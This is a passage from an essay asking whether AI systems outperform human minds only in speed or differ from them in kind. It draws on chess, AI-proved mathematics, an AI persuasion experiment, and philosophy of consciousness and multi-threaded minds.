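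The training did not teach another concept, which involved valuing space and active pieces above material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle on this concept before the training, but rejected AlphaZero's move in another afterwards because the opponent could try to hold on to extra material.

The study tested only four grandmasters and had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. But the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned, since they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played a different one.

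Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge may go beyond what people know but is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". Their results support this for some of the concepts they taught, but not for everything AlphaZero knows, because they had discarded any concept that another AI system failed to learn from examples. The concept that a grandmaster failed to learn might be impossible for people to learn, but a handful of puzzles can't show whether it is impossible or just difficult. AlphaZero's concepts therefore seem better than ours, but nobody has shown that they differ in kind.

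### Problems that nobody had solved

In mathematics, a system that solves an open problem has gone beyond anything people have published. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems from the research institute Epoch AI, doesn't test this, because the people who wrote the problems already know the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved six of the 48 problems in one run. By September 2026, a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, had set a record on the institute's index of mathematical ability, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, which is another reason to prefer open problems as a test.

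Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved mathematical problems. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of them, chose 68 still open in August 2026 that he considered especially difficult and interesting. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They had to write their proofs in Lean so that a computer could check them. GPT-6 Astra solved two, one by finding a counterexample and one by proving the conjecture. The other four solved none.

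A score of 3% is better than it sounds, because nobody had solved any of these problems and a mathematician with 72 hours for each would probably have solved none. The Lean requirement also makes the test harder than ordinary research. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about distances between points in a plane, its written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite.

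Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all its attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It disproved one conjecture in two of four attempts and proved two others in one of three attempts each. Running a system several times can therefore find proofs that a single run misses. This part of the gain is collective, like the gain from having several mathematicians work separately. But most of the problems remained unsolved after 172 attempts.

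Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026. This count includes any solutions by people, but many came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

That release, on 6 October 2026, consisted of 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model OpenAI had not made public. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. These figures don't give a success rate, because a family can contain several results and OpenAI published only what it considered significant.

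The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* also lists a claimed result on the Riemann zeta function that is weaker than the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathematicians had not confirmed either result when the article appeared.

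Checking began immediately, and on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from the end of November, reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, which the company said numbered in the thousands.

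A Lean proof shows that the conclusion follows if someone has stated the problem correctly in Lean, but the accompanying paper may contain a different argument. In September OpenAI published a solution to one case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution did not match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thinks the code contains a genuine solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

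In August, OpenAI announced ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results included ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. This weakens the claim that the model found everything itself, but human mathematicians also build on other people's ideas.

#### Faster or better

OpenAI says that the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Even if all 722 manuscripts counted as separate results, the total would be about 2,200 hours, or roughly one person's working year. That total leaves out failed attempts, and an hour of computing isn't the same as an hour of human thought. Still, no mathematician produces hundreds of research results in a year, so if most of the manuscripts hold up, the AI is clearly faster than human mathematicians.

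There is less evidence that AI systems are superior in quality. Some problems stay open because hardly anyone has worked on them rather than because they are hard. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested the model had posed them itself. Solving a problem that people would have solved a few years later is evidence of speed rather than quality. People were also making progress on the Unique Games Conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result when they heard rumours of an AI proof.

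The Erdős problems are better evidence of quality, because Bloom chose them for their difficulty. OpenAI's unreleased model solved many problems on his list, while GPT-6 Astra had solved only five even with extra attempts. The newer model may have better methods, but it may also have had a larger budget, and it didn't have to write every proof in Lean. Because the conditions differed, the results don't show whether the improvement came from better methods or more computation.

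The Hindustan Times describes papers from AI laboratories as "almost impenetrable to human minds". Bad writing is a simpler explanation for this than reasoning that people can't follow. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the manuscripts as AI slop. If mathematicians can understand a proof after rewriting it clearly, it was not beyond them. The strongest evidence so far that AI reasoning differs in kind from human reasoning would be a proof that Lean has verified but that good mathematicians still can't explain after years of study. The proofs are too recent for anyone to know whether any of them will meet that test.

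Mathematicians also increasingly work with these systems. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. A mathematician and an AI system working together can outperform either alone, which is a form of collective superiority that includes a person.

### Persuasion at machine speed

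Researchers studying persuasion came close to slowing an AI system to human speed to see what advantage remained, which mathematicians can't do with a proof-finding system. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI system, and rated their agreement again.

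The AI systems changed opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, and by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Forty-three of them then spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still changed opinions by 4.1 points less than the AI did. No individual persuader had an estimated effect larger than the AI's average.

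The researchers then limited the AI to messages of about 55 words, sent after about 92 seconds, to match the debaters. Its estimated advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied within a second.

The debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds, including time spent reading and thinking. At Zheng and Meister's 5 bits per word, that is about 3 bits per second. People read at roughly ten times that rate, so a human persuader leaves much of the reader's capacity unused. The AI used more of it, making about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers limited the AI. The number of claims predicted a group's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

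This is the clearest case of superiority in speed, with no sign of arguments that only a machine could invent. The experiment limited message length and slowed the AI at the same time, so it doesn't show which mattered more. It also didn't give people more time, and a debater with an hour for each message might still not write as persuasively as the AI.

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to one of 18 professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. This comparison did not include an AI at human speed, so it is less certain why the AI did better. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and about four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers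 had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. All the conversations were between strangers and in writing, so the results may not apply to persuasion by a canvasser at the door or by a friend.

People also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. The rating measures how its messages came across, and a system could write such messages, play chess or prove theorems whether or not it felt anything. How well or poorly a system performs is therefore not direct evidence of whether it has experience.

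### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and Turing Award winner, called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS" in a podcast, according to The Decoder. He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a co-author of the AlphaZero study, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

Hassabis thinks LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would be equally good at everything. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which LeCun co-authored, summarises Hassabis's argument that brains are general in the way a Turing machine is, since they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that people adapt extremely well, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to address.

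LeCun had also answered Hassabis online with a counting argument. If each of the optic nerve's million or so fibres is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs. A yes/no judgement about what a person sees assigns an answer to each input, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible judgements. If 32 bits describe each of a brain's 100 trillion connections, those connections can be set in at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) ways, so a brain can make only a minute fraction of the possible judgements.

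The calculation shows that brains are not universal in this sense, but neither is any computer that anyone could build. Nearly all of those judgements are also patternless lists of answers that no mind would ever need. The argument therefore doesn't show that a machine could be more general than a person in any useful way.

Chess partly supports each side. Evolution did not prepare people for chess, yet grandmasters play it very well and can learn new concepts from a machine, which fits Hassabis's view. But people play far worse than programs that run on a laptop, which fits LeCun's view that human brains are specialised for other things. Neither view implies that minds cannot exceed the human level. If LeCun is right, machines can surpass people at any task to which human brains are poorly suited. Even if people could learn anything computable, as Hassabis holds, a machine might learn in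 an afternoon what would take a person a thousand years.

Hassabis and LeCun have agreed more about current technology. In January 2026 both said that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, according to Fortune (2026), and Hassabis called the systems of the time "nowhere near" it. He has since become more optimistic, and The Decoder reports that he sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity, a point at which AI would transform the world extremely quickly. LeCun maintains that current language models are not intelligent, because a system demonstrates intelligence by solving new problems without prior training. The Erdős problems were new in the sense that nobody had solved them, but the models had trained on a great deal of mathematics, as human mathematicians do before they attempt such problems.

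## Would a mind without the filter be a different kind of mind?

The AI systems that outperform people still reduce their work to one sequence of moves, words or proof steps. Their success therefore doesn't show what a mind without this narrowing would be like. Nobody has removed it from a working mind, so Wolfram's third claim, that the result would not be "a mind like ours", remains philosophical. Whether it is true depends on what makes one mind different in kind from another, and on exactly what the mind would lose.

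### Four tests

We can compare a mind with a lesser one by asking at least four questions:

- Time: could the lesser mind reach the same results if it had longer?
- Understanding: could it understand those results once someone explained them?
- Subject: does the greater mind still have one point of view, as opposed to several or none?
- Purpose: does it still pursue anything?

So far, a difference in kind has meant one that more time, memory or copies of the lesser mind would not remove. If time is unlimited, almost no difference meets this standard. A person with enough paper can imitate any computer, so no computable mind could reach a result that we couldn't. If time is limited, whether a difference counts as one in kind depends on the limit. Eight billion people who each did one arithmetic operation per second would complete about 2.5 × 10^23 in a million years. A chip that does 10^15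 per second would complete as many in eight years. The people could never finish such a calculation in practice, even though the chip differs from them only in speed.

Understanding is a better test of whether a mind has ideas we lack, although we may fail to understand an idea only because it is difficult, as with AlphaZero's concepts. Wolfram expects that a bigger brain could give us at least a rough "explain-like-I'm-5" version of its thoughts. He also compares us to a dog that hears people discussing philosophy and catches only the occasional "sit" or "fetch". A simplified version might let us use an idea without understanding it, as people use phones without knowing how they work.

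Wolfram's claim mostly concerns the questions about subject and purpose, which have little to do with ability. A committee has several points of view but may achieve no more than its cleverest member could alone. A chess program can beat every person alive while choosing one move at a time in pursuit of one goal.

### Minds with other limits

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) traces much of human thought to three limits. People have little time, since even a long life lasts less than a million hours. They have a fixed amount of computation, because each person has one brain. And they can communicate only slowly, because nobody can copy one brain's contents into another.

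These three limits often don't apply to machines. Griffiths calculates that the text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take more than 5,000 years to say aloud without a break. Engineers can add processors to a machine, or copy what one machine has learned to another. Griffiths argues that people learn from a few examples because they have little time, break problems into parts because they can do little computation, and depend on language and teaching because they can't copy their thoughts.

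He describes the effect of limited computation with a rule. A thinker should choose the computation c that maximises

(expected value of the best action that c identifies) − (cost of c)

Suppose a rough plan is worth 6 points and takes 1 minute to work out, while a perfect plan is worth 10 and takes 8 minutes, and each minute of planning loses a point. The rough plan is better, by 5 points to 2. If the mind computes ten times faster, the perfect plan wins by 9.2 to 5.9. A mind with more computing power should therefore sometimes use a different method on the same problem, as well as work faster.

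The Rubik's cube shows how different the methods can be. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves and work through subgoals, such as completing one side. Their methods fit into a short booklet. Every arrangement has a solution of at most 20 moves, but these solutions have little structure that anyone could learn. Griffiths describes the shortest solutions as entries in a gigantic lookup table, though nobody has stored a table that covers every arrangement. Tomas Rokicki and colleagues proved that 20 moves are always enough without finding the shortest solution for each arrangement.

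A mind with such a table would beat every human cuber, and nobody could explain its choices in terms of subgoals. But the table would contain no idea that people had failed to grasp. Similarly, Go experts found some AI programs' moves alien because they served no recognisable subgoal, only a slightly better chance of winning many moves later. So strange choices are not enough to show that a mind has concepts beyond ours.

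Griffiths concludes that machines whose limits differ from ours have a "different flavor of intelligence". His argument doesn't establish a difference in kind if the test is whether the lesser mind could catch up given enough time, because that test gives the lesser mind what Griffiths thinks people are short of. But a person with unlimited time and computation, and the ability to copy thoughts, could catch up with the machine only by ceasing to think as people do. They might no longer need subgoals, teaching or perhaps even language.

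The theory explains why a mind might differ from ours but doesn't show that it must. Language models have had far more data than any person, but they still write out intermediate steps in words and divide problems into parts as people do, probably because they learned from people. Griffiths also expects some machines to face limits like ours. For example, a space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth would have to learn quickly and use little computation.

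None of his three limits requires a single stream of decisions. A mind short of time, computation and communication could still divide those resources among several trains of thought. His account therefore supports the idea that limits shape minds, but not Wolfram's view of which limit matters most.

### Does purpose need a single stream?

Wolfram suggests that people have such a definite sense of purpose because their brains concentrate everything into one stream of decisions and actions. Without that, he thinks, a system would only be computing. He also imagines the extreme case of a mind that spans the *ruliad*, his name for the combined result of all possible computations. Each ordinary mind occupies a small region of the ruliad, and a bigger brain occupies a larger one. In his view, a mind that covered all of it "becomes nothing" by being everything, and so would have no "thread of individual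 existence".

A mind that spans the whole ruliad would plausibly be a different kind of mind. It would carry out every plan along with its opposite, so we could not attribute any particular aim to it. But no one could build such a mind, and it has little in common with a brain whose filter lets through somewhat more than ours.

In more realistic systems, a narrow output often occurs without a purpose, and vice versa. SHA-256, a standard function for checking computer files, reduces a file of almost any size to 256 bits, but nobody thinks it has a goal. A controller that adjusted a million valves at once to keep a city's water pressure steady would have an enormous output, all serving one goal.

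A system with a purpose has to favour some outcomes over others and act accordingly. That does require selection, because favouring one outcome means rejecting alternatives. It doesn't require the system to select one action at a time. "Removing the filter" could therefore mean at least three things, with different consequences:

| | One wider filter | Several filters | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
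| Could people match it with more time? | Yes, for any computation they can do on paper | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, by running the same steps |
| Could they understand its results? | Perhaps not, if many facts make sense only together | Perhaps not, for the same reason | Only where the computation has a regularity they can grasp |
| Is there one subject? | Probably, if there was one before | One, several or no definite number | Not on Wolfram's account |
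| Does it have purposes? | Yes | Yes, though they may conflict | No, if nothing selects among outcomes |

Wolfram's claim is most plausible for a system with no filter at all. A person who could keep a thousand items in mind would differ enormously from us in what they could think about, but would still have a point of view and want things.

Wolfram himself allows for minds with several filters. He describes "multiway" minds whose threads of experience branch and later merge, forming a "graph of consciousness" instead of a stream. At a fork in the road, one thread of such a mind might think through the left route while another thinks through the right. When the threads merge, the mind remembers considering both at once. Its body still takes only one road, so the need for a single action doesn't rule out parallel thought.

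The ability to merge threads would distinguish this mind from two cooperating people, who have to share their conclusions in words. It would also go beyond Coconut's wordless reasoning, which is still a single sequence. Wolfram doesn't explain how two threads with incompatible memories or aims would merge. If one had decided to go home and the other to travel on, something would still have to choose between them.

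### Human experience as many streams

A mind with several threads would be less foreign if human minds already had more than one. In his philosophy thesis *Consciousness*, Opie (1998) argues that they do. He accepts the *polyphonic* view, that consciousness contains many items at once, over the *monophonic* view, that it contains one at a time. He grants that attention and deliberate thought may take one topic at a time, but he thinks Penrose and others have mistaken this for a fact about experience as a whole.

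Opie also distinguishes two versions of polyphony by analogy with sound recording, where instruments can share a single track or each have their own. Baars's global workspace resembles a single-track recording because all conscious contents pass through one system. Opie thinks the brain is multi-track, with many separate mechanisms that each produce part of experience. A person would then have "a number of distinct phenomenal consciousnesses", at least one for each sense, which seem unified because their contents normally agree.

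Opie's evidence comes partly from brain damage. One woman lost the ability to see motion after an injury to her visual cortex, but the rest of her vision seemed normal. People recovering from other damage to the visual cortex may first see movement without form or colour, then brightness, and then colours that don't belong to any object. Opie also describes Michael, a man who felt shapes in his hands when he tasted food. He could reach out and trace these shapes, but he couldn't see them.

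These cases show that the parts of experience can disappear separately or fail to match, but not that each part is conscious by itself. If experience arose at a single later stage that depended on the motion area, damage to that area would also remove motion from experience. Someone who feels an object they can't see may still have both experiences together, which could be why the mismatch is so striking. Opie adds that evolution tends to avoid central systems that need a lot of resources, but a shared stage can greatly reduce the wiring a brain needs.

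If Opie is right, Wolfram's single thread consists of attention and deliberate thought, and we already have more than one stream of experience. A multiway mind would then differ from us by having several trains of thought, which is a smaller change than going from one stream of experience to many.

#### The octopus

Wolfram mentions the octopus as an animal that might have several threads in one body. It has about 500 million neurons, more than half of them in its arms, and each arm can coordinate many of its own movements. For some time after being cut off, an arm will even pull away from a harmful stimulus. In *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) ask whether an octopus is one conscious subject or nine, one for the head and one for each arm.

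The behaviour of a severed octopus arm is weak evidence for nine minds, because the spinal cords of Sherrington's dogs could also move a leg after being cut off from the brain. There is also some evidence of central control. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues trained octopuses to send one arm through a maze to food that they could see but the arm could not smell. The animals' brains could therefore use sight to direct a single arm.

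Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *Counting subjects*, discuss how to find out whether some animals normally contain more than one conscious individual. Rethink Priorities' *Do brains contain many conscious subsystems?* casts doubt on hidden subjects within brains in general, arguing that a group of neurons can do something as sophisticated as a whole brain does and still lack the relationships that consciousness requires. The same caution applies to an octopus arm, whose complicated local control doesn't settle how many subjects the animal has.

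#### Subjects that don't come in whole numbers

Schwitzgebel and Nelson think the question "one or nine?" may have no exact answer. They define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that all occur together, as when someone tastes a cake and remembers a childhood holiday in the same moment. They describe a global workspace that serves two clusters of processes, A and B. Some information reaches every process in both clusters, some reaches only A or only B, and some reaches one process in each. They see no reason why there must be a sharp line between one subject whose parts communicate imperfectly and two subjects who share some information.

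Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins with joined heads and overlapping brains, may already provide a human case. They have different personalities, but each can report some of what the other senses.

We can apply the argument to a split brain. Suppose each half is conscious and someone reconnects them one fibre at a time. If there are two subjects at the beginning and one at the end, then either a single fibre turns two into one, or at some stages neither number is correct. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find a sudden change implausible because the underlying processes change gradually. Integrated information theory, however, implies sudden changes, since its mathematics always gives a whole number of subjects.

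Many people will object that they can't imagine being one and a third subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson answer that trying to imagine this is confused, because it means looking for a single definite experience in something that doesn't have one. People also can't imagine how echolocation feels to a bat, and this doesn't show that bats feel nothing. The answer removes an objection but doesn't prove that such subjects are possible. A gradual physical change could still have a sharp effect on experience, even if integrated information theory is the only current theory that gives a clear reason to expect one.

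A mind with several filters might therefore be neither one subject nor a group. One of its threads might learn what another was thinking through something between introspection and communication, a possibility that *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* raises. Judged by whether it is a single subject, such a mind would differ in kind from ours, although ten people might be able to do everything it did.

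### Would a superintelligence need experience?

Schneider suggests a different way in which a greater mind might be unlike ours. In Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), an essay first published in 2016, she argues roughly as follows:

1. In people, consciousness goes with new tasks that need attention and slow, deliberate focus.
2. A superintelligence would already be an expert in every subject, so it would rarely face such a task.
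3. It could therefore rely on unconscious processing, like an experienced driver on a familiar road.
4. If it could improve itself, it might eliminate consciousness to be more efficient.

The step about expertise assumes too much. If the world contains computationally irreducible processes, even a vast mind will keep encountering results it could not have predicted. Wolfram himself concludes that there will always be surprises. So a superintelligence might be familiar with everything we find difficult and still have hard problems of its own.

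The comparison with the driver is also doubtful. Opie, following Block, thinks that a driver who stops at a red light while planning dinner does see the red, but makes little use of the experience and soon forgets it. If so, expertise reduces attention and memory but may leave experience in place. The same dispute over what reports show about experience affects the laboratory experiments, and the driver's later statement that they noticed nothing can't settle it.

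Whether anyone could remove experience to gain efficiency depends on what experience is. Opie identifies it with information that the brain represents in stable patterns of activity, so on his theory a superintelligence could not remove experience without losing the information. Lamme's and Tononi's theories connect experience to feedback and integration, so an engineer might remove a system's experience by changing its wiring while preserving its behaviour. Tononi and Koch hold that a conventional computer would have almost no experience even if it simulated a brain perfectly. None of these theories makes experience depend on a narrow stream of decisions, so on any of them a mind could lose its bottleneck and stay conscious.

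Schneider proposes to test whether silicon can support consciousness by replacing parts of the brain involved in conscious functions with chips. If patients lost some kind of experience, engineers could try another material. But a chip that did exactly the same work as the neurons would leave the patient's reports unchanged, whether or not the experience was lost. If the reports changed, the chip might simply have done the work badly.

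#### Experience and complexity

In *On the Conflation of Consciousness and Cognitive Complexity*, Schleisman and Levin (2026) deny that consciousness depends on how complex a mind is. One of their examples is the writer Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and later described a rich inner life. They also discuss EG, a woman born without a left temporal lobe, an area that most people use for language. She completed graduate school and learned Russian so well that she dreamed in it.

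Even if experience comes from reducing a flood of sensory data, Keller's case makes it unlikely that the size of the reduction determines how much experience a person has. Nearly all of the billion bits per second that Zheng and Meister attribute to the senses come from the eyes, so Keller's brain had far less to reduce. Her experience doesn't seem to have shrunk in proportion. But her brain still had to turn touch, smell and taste into one stream of action, so her case doesn't show that experience would survive without any narrowing.

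Another of their cases, a man with hydrocephalus who supposedly had about 5% of a normal brain, is less convincing because fluid had pressed his brain into a thin layer and nobody measured how much tissue he had lost. Schleisman and Levin favour a theory associated with the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, which traces basic awareness to the brainstem's monitoring of the body. If he is right, a mind that lacked our filter but felt the state of a body could be conscious, while a brilliant program with no body might not be.

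#### A list of indicators

In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues used several theories of consciousness to compile 14 indicators that an AI system might be conscious. They assumed *computational functionalism*, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. According to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), they found no existing system with more than a few of the indicators, but thought that engineers could probably use current techniques to build systems with each indicator. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) reports that researchers have since built a system designed to meet all the indicators from global workspace theory.

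Only one of the 14 indicators is a workspace with limited capacity. Others concern feedback, self-monitoring, a model of attention, and having a body or goals. A mind without a bottleneck could therefore satisfy much of the list. Butlin, Long and colleagues treat the indicators as evidence that makes consciousness more likely, so the absence of one would not rule out consciousness.

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini rely more heavily on the workspace in *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), where they argue that if global workspace theory is correct, language agents might easily be made conscious, if they aren't already. A language agent is a program that combines a language model with a memory, goals and a planning routine. One design from 2023 records everything a simulated character observes, then retrieves only the memories that are recent, important and relevant. The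 model bases the character's next action on this selection, so retrieval acts as a bottleneck.

According to Butlin and colleagues, a workspace has to hold less than the modules that feed it can produce together, because this limit makes the modules share information efficiently. In a hypothetical case where the modules produce 100,000 bits at a time, a workspace that holds 50,000 or even 99,999 bits would satisfy the condition, but one that holds 100,000 would not. A filter could therefore be thousands of times wider than a human one and still satisfy the indicator.

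It is hard to believe that adding the last bit of capacity to the workspace would end experience, especially if the limit only reduces the resources that sharing takes. A defender of workspace theory could reply that consciousness requires modules to compete, and that competition fades gradually as the workspace grows. But then consciousness should fade gradually too, and the defender needs to explain why a mind that shares more information would be less conscious.

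The workspace criteria may also be too easy to meet. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes a network with only two outer neurons and a small workspace that meets the theory's functional conditions. On a cautious reading, the theory covers only healthy adults, in whom a broadcast network is sufficient for consciousness. On an ambitious reading, it covers any system with the right organisation, which would seem to include the tiny network. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) identifies a problem with a common test, in which researchers remove a trained system's workspace and watch performance fall. The drop shows that the system needs the workspace, but not that the workspace carries the information it was designed to carry. An AI system could therefore appear to meet the criteria while using its workspace for something else.

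### How strange could a mind be?

All of these comparisons start from human minds, and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan has tried to describe a wider range. In *Conscious exotica*, a 2016 essay on what Aaron Sloman had called the space of possible minds, he rated beings by how human-like they are and by how much capacity for consciousness they have. A being could score low on human-likeness and high on consciousness. Losing the filter might make a mind much less human-like without reducing its capacity for consciousness.

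Shanahan argues that we could recognise such a being as conscious only by engaging with it, by sharing a world with it and discovering what it is trying to do. Purpose is therefore important evidence. A multiway mind might convince us after long acquaintance, but a system that pursued nothing would give us nothing to engage with, and so no grounds for calling it conscious. It might still have experience, unless one holds that undetectable experience makes no sense.

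The philosopher David Roden goes further in *Posthuman Life* (2014), arguing that no principle we can know in advance limits how far our technological descendants might differ from us. They might not have beliefs, language or a unified self in any sense we recognise. Part of his argument is that people don't fully grasp even their own experience, so introspection can't reveal what every possible mind must be like. He thinks we would have to make posthuman minds, or become them, to find out what they are like.

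Roden argues persuasively that introspection is weak, but his conclusion is too strong if it means we can predict nothing about a posthuman mind. Such a mind would still have to obey physics, use energy to erase information and take time to send signals between its parts. If it acted for a purpose, it would also have to select among outcomes. People can predict that AlphaZero will beat a grandmaster even when they can't predict any of its moves, because they know its goal is to win. For a system without purposes, they would have to find some other regularity or run the computation and see what happened.
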